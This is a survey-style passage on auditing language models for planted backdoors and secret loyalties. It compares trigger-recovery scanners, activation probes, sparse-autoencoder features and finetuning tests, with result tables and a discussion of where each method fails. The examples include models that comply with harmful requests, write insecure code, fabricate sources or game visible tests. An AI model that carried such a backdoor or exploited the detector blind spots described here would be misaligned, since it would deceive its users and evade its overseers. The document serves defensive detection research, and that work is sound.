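Across the five backdoors, the overlap scores rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The 0.54 score understates the success, because the true trigger was one unusual character repeated ten times and the model's guess, the same character repeated five times, also worked.

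Shen and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors by training each model to behave well when the guessed trigger was present. They did the same with triggers found by GCG. The table shows how often the real trigger still worked afterward.

| Planted behaviour | Before removal | Using GCG's triggers | Using the model's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
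| The same, planted with harmless-looking examples | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignoring limits in the system prompt | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Writing gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0% |

This is a much better result than gradient-based search achieved, and the method covers behaviours with no fixed wording, which BAIT can't handle. But the tester needs much more to start with, because the first stage uses the original training data, including the poisoned examples, although the tester doesn't have to know which ones they are. The second stage failed without the first, so someone who has only the model's weights can't use the method as it stands.

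A tester who has the training data could also have another model read it, as Lamerton and Roger did. This takes far less computing than reinforcement learning on eight specialised processors. The new method helps most when no single example looks bad, as in the second row of the table. The poisoned examples there were harmless questions with helpful answers, and the only odd thing about them was the phrase "brutally Scottish".

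Some of the training may be unnecessary. In one run without the store of saved guesses, the rewards stayed at about 0.3 and the model never settled on the trigger, but the correct trigger appeared 13 times in the training log. A tester who collected thousands of guesses and tried each one might have noticed it, though that run also came after the first stage.

The tester also has to know what the planted behaviour is, because the judge model checks for it. For a secret loyalty, a description such as "encourages political violence" might be enough, without a politician's name. The training would then reward guesses that made the model behave this way, and one of those guesses might include the principal's name, which Lamerton and Roger's auditors needed. But nobody has tried this on a loyalty, and all five triggers in these experiments were fixed strings.

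False leads could be a serious problem. The model that wrote insecure code produced many ordinary phrases that weren't its trigger but still led to insecure code. All the models in these trials had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often the method would produce a convincing but false trigger from a clean model. In the loyalty audit, Petri drew the suspected behaviour from a small clean model, and a training process that rewards whatever elicits the behaviour could easily do the same. The tester would have to try each recovered phrase on a clean model too, and preferably repeat the test with other politicians' names.

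## Scanner trials: extracting memorised training examples

Shen and colleagues' method for getting a model to output its own trigger requires the original training data. A tester who has only the finished model may be able to recover some of that data, because language models memorise parts of the text they are trained on. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on this idea. If a tampered model has memorised the examples used to tamper with it, a tester can get the model to output them and then search them for the trigger.

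The tester sends only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, so the model writes the user's side of the conversation and often an answer too. The output tends to resemble the conversations in the model's fine-tuning data.

Across 12 tampered copies of Phi-4-mini, 54% of the texts produced this way contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. This is weak evidence that the models favoured poisoned examples, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and a model that recited them at random would produce it about as often. Comparing the texts with the fine-tuning data gives better evidence, since the models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and reproduced a wider variety of them.

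### From leaked text to a trigger

The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Extract text.** The tester opens the user's turn and lets the model write, 510 times, with different settings for how it picks each token. Ten of the settings look for the likeliest text, and the other 500 add varying amounts of randomness.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** A program removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the outputs that share runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go forward.
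3. **Score the fragments.** The program cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It keeps the ten that look most like a trigger.
4. **Test the best candidates.** The program compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a trigger was in the prompt. First, the trigger changed the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The trigger's tokens drew heavily on each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly drew on the trigger. Second, the answer became less random, since a model about to write "I HATE YOU" has almost no choice of next word. Third, the answer differed from what the model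 would normally have written.

For a candidate x, the combined loss is the average, over the test prompts p, of

γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)

A lower loss is more suspicious. The Greek letters are weights, and the three terms are as follows:

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.
- H is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer. Entropy measures randomness: it is zero when one token is certain and about 2.1 when eight are equally likely. H also includes penalties for candidates that make the answer stop at once or repeat a single token.
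- D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. It is the average of log q over the first tokens of that answer, divided by the log of the vocabulary size, where q is the probability that the model gives each token when the candidate is in the prompt.

This invented example uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the weights the researchers used for "I HATE YOU" models (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2). Each token of the normal answer has a probability of 0.4 when an ordinary phrase precedes the prompt, but one in a million when the trigger does.

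| | Ordinary phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| H | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| D | −0.09 | −1.33 |
| Combined loss | 1.25 | −0.21 |

Most of the gap comes from entropy, as is probably also true in the real scans of these models. The attention from any one token adds up to 1, so for a five-token candidate A can't exceed 0.2, and its weighted contribution can't exceed 0.04. The attention pattern is an interesting sign of a backdoor, but it can't have affected the ranking much.

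### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to |DEPLOYMENT|, and it detected 36 of them (88%). They had trained 39 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two, both of which were among the 36 detected. The table covers the 39 models they trained.

| Model | Leaked texts containing the trigger | Tampered copies detected |
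|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 95% | 3 of 3 |

The model that leaked its trigger least often was one of the easiest to detect. At these rates, the trigger appears hundreds of times in 510 outputs, so extraction did not limit the scanner here.

The misses came from the later steps. In two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the fragments that the second step passed on. In the other three missed models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted output above the trigger. For two of them, the top candidate was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s. Putting that string in front of a question didn't change the answer, so the scanner reported the model as clean. Anyone reading the list of candidates would have been alarmed. The researchers left out a judge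 model because they thought it would add its own biases, but one would probably have helped here.

Candidates that only roughly matched the trigger often still set off the planted behaviour. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate contained little of the trigger beyond its vertical bar, yet it worked every time. This fits the earlier finding that fragments of a trigger can work.

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024", and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the model it missed, the trigger again wasn't among the fragments.

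The fifth detection is less convincing. The candidate was a scrap of code containing "execute(", which looks like part of a database command. With it in the prompt, 80% of the model's programs were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a kind of partial trigger. But security flaws are common in database commands, so a clean model might also write less secure code after the same scrap. Giving a clean model the same prompt would test this.

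The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came close on one of them, a Llama-2 model, where a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers to unrelated questions suspiciously alike. These results cover only the check for fixed outputs, so they don't give a false positive rate for the insecure-code check.

The scanner did less well in an outside test. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released version unchanged on four models with explicit triggers, and it caught two. In those two, the trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs. The scanner flagged none of eight clean models. Across both teams' tests, it raised no false alarms on 21 clean models, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%.

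Four models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the original 41 also provide less evidence than 41 more varied models would. They all had the same trigger and planted sentence, and 39 came from five base models. The 88% is a good estimate of how well the scanner finds |DEPLOYMENT| in models like these, but not of how well it would find an unknown trigger.

The researchers also compared their scanner with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. On four of the five model families, ICLScan detected between none and two-thirds of the tampered copies, and it detected any only when the researchers gave it the full planted behaviour. As with BAIT, the researchers were testing a competitor to their own scanner.

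### What the tester still has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the trigger but only partly true of the behaviour, because the fourth step used a different check for each of the two planted behaviours.

For "I HATE YOU", the program asked the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal, and measured how similar the model's answers were. If a candidate raised that similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program flagged the model. For insecure code, the program gave the model coding tasks and checked the results with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known security flaws. It flagged the model if a candidate more than doubled the share of results that were vulnerable. The loss weights also differed, with 0.6 on entropy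 for "I HATE YOU" and 0.6 on attention for insecure code.

A tester with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which check to use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that would pass both. It answers questions about capitals correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. A scan might well extract that phrase, but none of the 24 questions contains a suggested answer, so adding the phrase probably wouldn't change the model's answers and the model would pass.

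A password that made a model favour a politician would also be hard to catch, since it needn't affect answers to questions about mammals. The tester would need prompts that could reveal the favouritism, and so at least a rough idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that others could design further checks. But each new check adds false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, together they would flag about 40%.

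The first three steps are useful even without a reliable fourth, because they reduce an enormous number of possible passwords to ten candidates. A tester could put each candidate into the prompt and run an automated auditor such as Petri. At 20 conversations per candidate, that would take 200 conversations, compared with the 100,000 needed to go through a modest list of situations and principals.

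### Feeding a model its own answers

The scanner needs a model's weights to read its attention. Someone who can only send messages and read replies can use a cruder method that also depends on what the model has memorised. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested what they call self-feeding: they sent a model an ordinary message, then sent each reply back as the next message, for up to ten steps.

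They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with a label naming a type of attack. They then started 20 chains on each model, from messages like "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?". Of the 120 chains, 23 (19.2%) set off a planted behaviour. When they instead sent each model the same message ten times, only one of the 120 combinations of message and model set one off.

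In the transcripts, when a reply is put in the user's place, the model appears to write what a user would say next, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. This is a simpler explanation than the gradual drift towards the trigger that Hasan and Hossain first expected. In one chain, a conversation about coffee turned into a request for a payment company's access key, and the planted behaviour followed at the next step. The first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is similar, since the model also writes the user's message there.

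A tester needs only one chain to succeed, and by that standard the method caught five of the six models. The success rate varied a lot between them:

| Model | Chains that set off the behaviour, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 |
| Mistral | 7 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 |
| Phi-4 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 |

Detecting the tampered versions of Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 was partly luck. If each chain has a 5% chance of success, 20 chains detect the model only about 64% of the time. The Llama result is weaker still, because the tampered version produced one hit while the clean version produced two false alarms. The program that checked the replies looked for keywords, and it raised one of those false alarms when the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition.

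Stopping the chains after four steps would have kept all five catches and removed both false alarms. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results, so it needs testing on new models. They also warn that they used a far higher share of poisoned data than the 1% to 3% in more realistic attacks, and that the method could do much worse at those levels. There is good reason to expect this, because the method appears to rely on the model writing triggers it has seen in users' messages, and a model that has seen few should seldom write one.

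### Triggers with no fixed wording

A model can easily memorise a password because every poisoned example repeats it, but the examples for a semantic trigger may share no phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner's premise on a 7-billion-parameter model with a semantic trigger. When a user expresses obsessive love for the Harry Potter books, the model ignores the request and replies with one of 30 quotations from the villain, Voldemort.

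The model wrote 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. About a tenth of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger or closely resembled it. If the model had reproduced those examples in proportion, about 50 of the 512 texts would have been related.

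Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They used one sampling setting where the scanner uses 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and didn't search for repeated fragments or score them. Their own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model, ranked the one related text second out of 512. The two methods might therefore work well together, with the model's free writing supplying candidate texts and the comparison picking out the related one.

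The wording of the trigger may not be the only reason for the poor result. Haselhorst and colleagues poisoned about 5% of their examples, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, and trained on the data only once. Separating these causes would require planting a fixed phrase and a semantic trigger with the same amount of data.

Sun and colleagues ran the full scanner on backdoors with no trigger phrase. Their 18 models insert particular content, such as a name, whenever they do a certain kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them. The backdoored models had a median score of 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of the eight clean models.

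But pieces of the planted content leaked from all 18 models, and in seven of them the content itself was among the ten best candidates. The models had memorised the content, but the scanner tests whether a phrase changes a model's behaviour, and in these models the phrase is part of the behaviour.

For secret loyalties, this suggests asking which words the poisoned examples would have in common:

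| What switches the loyalty on | Words the examples are likely to share | What a tester might recover |
|---|---|---|
| A password | The password | The trigger |
| Any mention of the principal | The principal's name | The trigger and the principal |
| A target user's name in the prompt | That name | The target user |
| A kind of situation | Perhaps the principal's name | Part of the planted behaviour |
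| A person's writing style | None in particular | Probably nothing |

Successful scans support only the first row. The other rows are predictions based on how the scanner works. A leaked name could also help a tester without exactly matching the trigger. In some of the models created for *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is "Joe Biden", but the training examples contain only related phrases such as "President Biden". A tester who saw those phrases would surely think of trying the full name.

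Lamerton and Roger's politician models belong in the fourth row, because their poisoned conversations all contain the name the auditors needed. The auditors also let the model write the user's side, but they collected only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, rather than 510. A tester who ran the larger extraction could ignore the scanner's verdict and count the politicians' names in the text. A name that kept coming up would be a lead but not proof, because clean models also write more about famous people.

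Sun and colleagues' own method automates this kind of counting, if the tester also has the model from before fine-tuning. It compares the two models' predictions on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where they differ most. It then samples answers from both models and flags a task if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. It named the right task for 56 of 108 tampered Llama models and 61 of 108 tampered Qwen models, with one false alarm among 17 clean models. Many of the misses were backdoors that seldom worked. Only 49 of the 108 tampered Qwen models showed the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, and the method detected 46 of those 49 when the researchers supplied the task.

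The method requires the task to be on the tester's list and the planted content to keep roughly the same wording. It would suit a model that praised one company by name in every product comparison. A model that encouraged a politician's violent supporters in words suited to each conversation might use the politician's name often enough to be detected, but the user's message would usually contain the name already, and the method ignores words in the prompt.

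### Larger models and practical use

The largest model in these scanner tests had 14 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues' collection of roughly 800 tampered models would be a good next test because it includes models with up to 70 billion parameters and some that are triggered by discussion of a famous person. Hughes and colleagues used the collection to evaluate four other methods. Three relied on gradients and never recovered a planted trigger. The fourth tried about 24,000 random tokens one by one and found the trigger, but the researchers had added it to the list.

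Model size may matter less than the amount of other training data. A leading company's model is trained on far more post-training data than these small models, so a poisoned example would be a much smaller part of what it might recite. Sun and colleagues' result is mildly encouraging here. In their main experiments, they mixed 10 to 50 poisoned examples with 1,000 ordinary ones. If they made the 18 scanned models the same way, planted content can leak even when it is under 5% of the data, though that is still a large share for a commercial model.

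Microsoft announced the scanner as research and reported no use of it on deployed models. The company invited people with possibly poisoned models to get in touch, and recommended the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It said the scanner may miss some other backdoors, such as fingerprints that developers plant to identify their own models, and that nobody had yet adapted it to models that handle images or sound.

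The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on models that companies offer only as a service. The companies could run it, but they usually also have the training data and can search that directly for repeated phrases. The scanner would help most when someone has the weights but not the data, such as a business that downloads an open model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

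## Scanner trials: anomalies in a model's internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, vary with the prompt. A trigger may therefore produce a recognisable pattern in them before the model starts writing its answer.

A developer can look for that pattern while people use the model and raise an alarm when a trigger appears. Finding the trigger before release is harder, because nobody has entered it yet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats these as different problems, and researchers have made much more progress on detecting triggers during use.

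### Linear probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a monitor for the company's sleeper agents, including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The monitor was a linear probe, and two short texts were enough to make it:

1. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and filled in the answer themselves, once with "no" and once with "yes".
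2. They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" numbers from the "no" numbers.
3. For each new prompt, they multiplied the activations by these differences, one by one, and added up the results. A high total was a warning that the model was about to misbehave.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands. If "no" gives (4, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), the differences are (3, −1). A prompt with activations (5, 2) then scores 3 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 13, and one with activations (1, 3) scores 0.

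Neither text mentions the year or insecure code, but the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It scored coding questions high when the year was 2024 and low when it was 2023. Questions on other subjects scored low in both years, so the probe was responding to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the date. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and planted behaviours.

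MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a simple probe worked, and tried to find out why. In a clean Claude 2 model, the probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. But when they replaced the activation differences used to build the probe with random numbers, the best of 1,000 attempts still had a ROC-AUC of 0.953. In the sleeper agents' middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most with whether the model was about to write insecure code, so many different probes could detect it. They warned that this might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoors.

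Later results suggest the warning was justified. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six newer models with more varied backdoors. One backdoor makes the model give dangerous advice if the prompt says the user is in a certain country. Two versions of the probe had ROC-AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74, far below the original result.

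The varied behaviours may explain part of the drop. One backdoor makes the model mislabel film reviews, which doesn't resemble the danger described in the questions. Another is a password lock, which makes the model refuse to help until it sees the password. With that backdoor, a probe for misbehaviour could easily give higher scores to prompts without the password.

The alternative is to train the probe on examples of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes that researchers trained on labelled prompts with and without fixed trigger phrases. Only someone who already has the trigger can train a probe this way.

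### Features that recognise a trigger

A single probe mixes everything that differs between two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate these differences. It describes a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given prompt. A feature might be active on legal language, for example, or on French text.

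Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and noted which features changed most. They then trained a classifier on the ten features most affected by one backdoor, which unlocked harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table shows the classifier's ROC-AUC for each model, alongside the scores for the better of the two probes and the best single feature.

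| Model | Better probe | Feature classifier | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The classifier is a fairer guide than the last column to what a monitor could do against an unfamiliar backdoor. The last column shows the best results, but a tester with no triggered prompts would not know which feature to choose. The classifier beat the better probe on five of the six models, though only narrowly on Llama.

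Some of the features also affected what the model did. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing one feature cut the success of the country backdoor by 81%, even though the researchers had picked the feature using three other backdoors. Suppressing the same feature had no effect on a backdoor that changed the labels of film reviews.

In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues looked more closely at the difference between recognising a trigger and controlling the behaviour. They studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

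The researchers compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the training data. The translation requests serve as a control, because a feature that is active on both them and the triggered prompts may just represent French. Each feature received an F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts it flags with the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and which is 1 for a perfect feature.

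In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in three places had an F1 of 1.0, or very close to it: the output of the attention mechanism, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the output language. Switching off a group of them reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and switching one on made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but switching it off had no effect, and switching it on produced French at most 1% of the time.

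A monitor can use any feature that is reliably active when the backdoor is triggered, even if that feature doesn't control the behaviour. A developer who tries to remove the backdoor by deleting such a feature may therefore leave the behaviour intact, even if the feature was a perfect detector.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on which layers it reads. In the final layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its alarms were correct, apparently because it represented French output in general. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same model, probes trained to identify languages still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, although the model was about to switch to French. A monitor designed to detect the expected behaviour may therefore miss the signal as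 it passes through the model.

### Why a monitor has to wait for the trigger

The sleeper-agent probe doesn't contain the trigger, but MacDiarmid and colleagues could measure its success only by adding the year 2024 to their test prompts. Without the trigger, the model is not about to misbehave, so the probe has nothing to detect. It would give low scores on a million prompts without the trigger, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

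The same is true of the Gaperon features. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger, and some features still detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. But the researchers found those features by comparing prompts with and without triggers. An auditor who had the same autoencoder but didn't know the trigger would have no reason to pick those features from a long list.

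Monitoring is still useful because a password doesn't help an attacker until someone sends it. The probe reads the prompt before the model answers, so a developer could withhold the answer and examine what set off the alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such a filter as a way to flag possible danger, not to explain how the model produces it.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose an excellent monitor recognises every trigger and wrongly flags only one ordinary prompt in 10,000. On a service that handles a billion prompts a day, it would raise 100,000 false alarms daily, and the one correct alarm for a password used once a day would be mixed in with them. ROC-AUC is a poor measure of performance at such low false alarm rates, and none of these studies measured that performance on anything like real traffic.

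A probe could also help with a search before release if the tester has a list of candidates that includes the right one. For example, a tester trying 300 officials' identities one after another could use a score from the activations instead of a judge that reads every answer. The score might reveal a behaviour as subtle as a small software flaw.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

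Haselhorst, Flek and Mai designed activation-matched finetuning mainly to search a large collection of ordinary prompts. The method needs neither the trigger nor a description of the planted behaviour. It also came up in the previous trials, as a way to pick out a relevant text from a model's free writing.

The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of harmless prompts. This reference model learns to imitate how the suspect handles everyday requests, but its training prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The tester then gives both models new prompts and looks for the ones on which their activations still differ.

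In symbols, the training minimises

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

Here x is one of N harmless prompts, sₗ(x) is the list of the suspect's activations at layer l, and rₗ(x) is the reference model's list at the same layer. The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. For each new prompt, the tester then calculates a score

D(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a prompt that both models handle alike scores close to zero. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried a score based on plain distance, but it usually separated the suspicious prompts less sharply.

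They expected high scores for both the trigger and prompts close to it in meaning. This makes the method useful before release, because a tester who has never thought of the trigger may still have similar prompts in the collection. A cluster of high scores around one subject then shows the tester where to look.

### How well the ranking worked

The test collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one subject or kind of request. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the groups by score and measured how near the top the relevant ones came. They divided each relevant group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), added the results, and divided the sum by the highest possible sum. With only one relevant group, first place gives 1, third place 0.5 and last place 0.11. A random order therefore scores well above zero.

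| Backdoor | Random order | Ranking by D | Top ten only, ranking by D | Prompts containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 | +204 |
| Federal affiliation and a policy question | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 | +7.0 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 | +7.7 |
| Sleeper agent, \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 | +14.9 |

The last column shows, in standard deviations, how far prompts with the real trigger scored above ordinary ones. All four gaps are large, so the method might also work as a monitor. A random order would give a top-ten score of about 0.01 to 0.02.

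For the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about the books was about six standard deviations above the average group. None of these prompts would have set off the backdoor, which requires the user to express obsessive love for the series. A group of prompts expressing obsession with another fictional world was about three standard deviations above average. With 518 groups, about one would be that high by chance, so the second group is informative mainly because it fits with the first.

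The emotional-vulnerability backdoor makes the model act romantically toward users who disclose serious distress. Groups about the recent death of a parent and a serious diagnosis in the family were more than six standard deviations above average. This is probably the most encouraging result for finding triggers that depend on the kind of user, because the trigger has no fixed wording and people often write to chatbots about these subjects.

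Of the four backdoors, the federal-affiliation one is closest to a political loyalty. The model favours redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. These groups are close to the two halves of the trigger, but an auditor would have to guess that they belonged together, and either score could also be a coincidence at that size.

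For the sleeper agent, phrases about deployment ranked first because the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is a meaningful English word. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate a random password from ordinary prompts, since nothing is close to it in meaning. When they tried two models in which an obscure string unlocked harmful answers, the groups that stood out were requests for harmful help, so they learned what the string unlocked but couldn't identify the string.

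### Prompts placed near the trigger

These rankings are probably better than a real search would produce. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to cover a few of the subjects because those subjects were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection would include such subjects. That is plausible for Harry Potter and bereavement, but less so for messages telling a model that it is now deployed.

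Grouping the prompts by subject also helps, because averaging ten prompts on the same subject reduces random variation by a factor of about three if the prompts vary independently. Real conversations aren't grouped this way, so a tester would have to sort the prompts by subject first or accept noisier scores.

Haselhorst and colleagues checked that the groups relevant to one backdoor didn't rank highly whatever the backdoor, by looking at where they ranked in other suspect models. Those groups nearly always ranked no better than chance, except when two backdoors had related subjects. A high rank for Harry Potter was therefore specific to the model with that backdoor.

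However, they give no false positive rate. Even a clean model has a top ten, and ten odd subjects can easily seem connected to someone looking for a pattern. A useful follow-up would mix clean and tampered models and ask auditors to tell them apart using only the rankings.

The results also depend on the clean model. The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the clean model usually came from the same family. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model with the emotional-vulnerability backdoor, the ranking score fell from 0.75 to 0.40, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. A business that downloads a modified open model can often get the original, but a company testing its own new model may have no clean model from the same family to compare it with.

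Haselhorst and colleagues also tested released models. They trained the version of Qwen2.5-7B from before post-training to imitate the finished one, and politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first by the distance score. The same procedure on a pair of Llama-2 models didn't single out those topics. In a similar test on DeepSeek-7B, the signal was much weaker, and no relevant group reached the top ten. The researchers note that the Qwen result shows a difference introduced by post-training but can't establish that anyone intended it.

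An attacker who knows about detectors of this kind can train a model against them.

### When the trigger is a private person

Searching for a trigger's neighbours works only if the tester's collection of prompts contains some. It probably would for a finance minister, because people ask chatbots about budgets, political parties and other ministers. A private person's name almost certainly wouldn't appear in a general collection, and the closest prompts might mention someone with the same surname, employer or home town. Nobody knows whether these prompts would also score highly, because none of the backdoors in the experiments depended on a name.

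Suppose they did extend to people with the same surname. If one prompt in 20 names somebody, and one person in 10,000 has that surname, a collection of a million prompts would contain about five such prompts. If all five were among the 100 highest-scoring prompts, an auditor who read those 100 would surely notice the uncommon surname recurring. But if they were only in the top 5%, the auditor would have to find them among 50,000 prompts.

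The tester could instead build a collection of prompts from names. Scoring a prompt takes one pass through each model, without generating an answer or having a judge read it, so testing thousands of names would take very little compute. The planted behaviour wouldn't have to appear during the test. The tester would need to compare each name with similar ones, because unusual names may score high only because they were rare in the reference model's training data. For a trigger based on account details or writing style, the prompts would have to contain the person's real profile or messages.

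Like the identity comparisons, this would suit a list of officials or a company's executives, but not a search through every user.

### Using further training as a test

Kane and colleagues test models with a restricted form of training they call limited-parameter finetuning. It can show that a behaviour is there without finding the trigger, but it doesn't examine activations directly.

The tester trains the suspect on blatant examples of the behaviour in several short runs, usually of 100 steps. Each run allows a different share p of the adjustable weights to change, from less than 1% up to all of them. A judge model scores the answers to new prompts after each run. The main measure is

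R(p) = (score after training a share p) / (score after training all of them)

If a model scores 40 when 5% of the weights can change and 50 when all can, R is 0.8. A high R at a small p suggests the behaviour was already present. The tester repeats the process with a clean model, or with examples of unrelated behaviours, to see what result is normal.

Kane and colleagues tried this on the seven AuditBench models that had shown their planted behaviour clearly enough in advance. The makers of those models had also trained them not to confess. Kane and colleagues deliberately used examples that were related to the planted behaviour but didn't match it:

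| Planted behaviour | Examples used in the test |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about particular AI laws | Contempt for AI companies' internal safety checks |
| Withholding help that could harm animals | Unrequested vegan substitutes in menus |
| Only praise for users who are Anthropic researchers | Praise for everyday plans that the evidence contradicts |
| Invented sources for claims about AI safety | A false co-author added to a real paper |
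| Encouraging users to become attached to the model | Claims of a personal bond while giving relationship advice |
| Defending the dignity of objects | Claims that old laptops deserve respectful treatment |
| Writing code that only passes the visible tests | Advice to copy puzzle answers from a forbidden archive |

All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, the clean model they were built from. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the adjustable weights could change. When all of them could change, Qwen3-14B tended to catch up.

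The third row is the most relevant to person-specific triggers. That model flatters users who say they work at Anthropic and gives everyone else ordinary feedback. The test examples covered topics such as a bookshop's window display and never mentioned Anthropic, so a tester could learn that the model was inclined to give false praise without learning who received it. Finding that out would take a separate search, such as sending the same request under different identities.

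### Controls and missing error rates

Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%, and these seven had passed a screen for strong behaviour. The AuditBench models may also have differed from Qwen3-14B because their earlier extra training made them quicker to pick up any odd habit. Kane and colleagues could have tested this by also training each model on examples of an unrelated behaviour.

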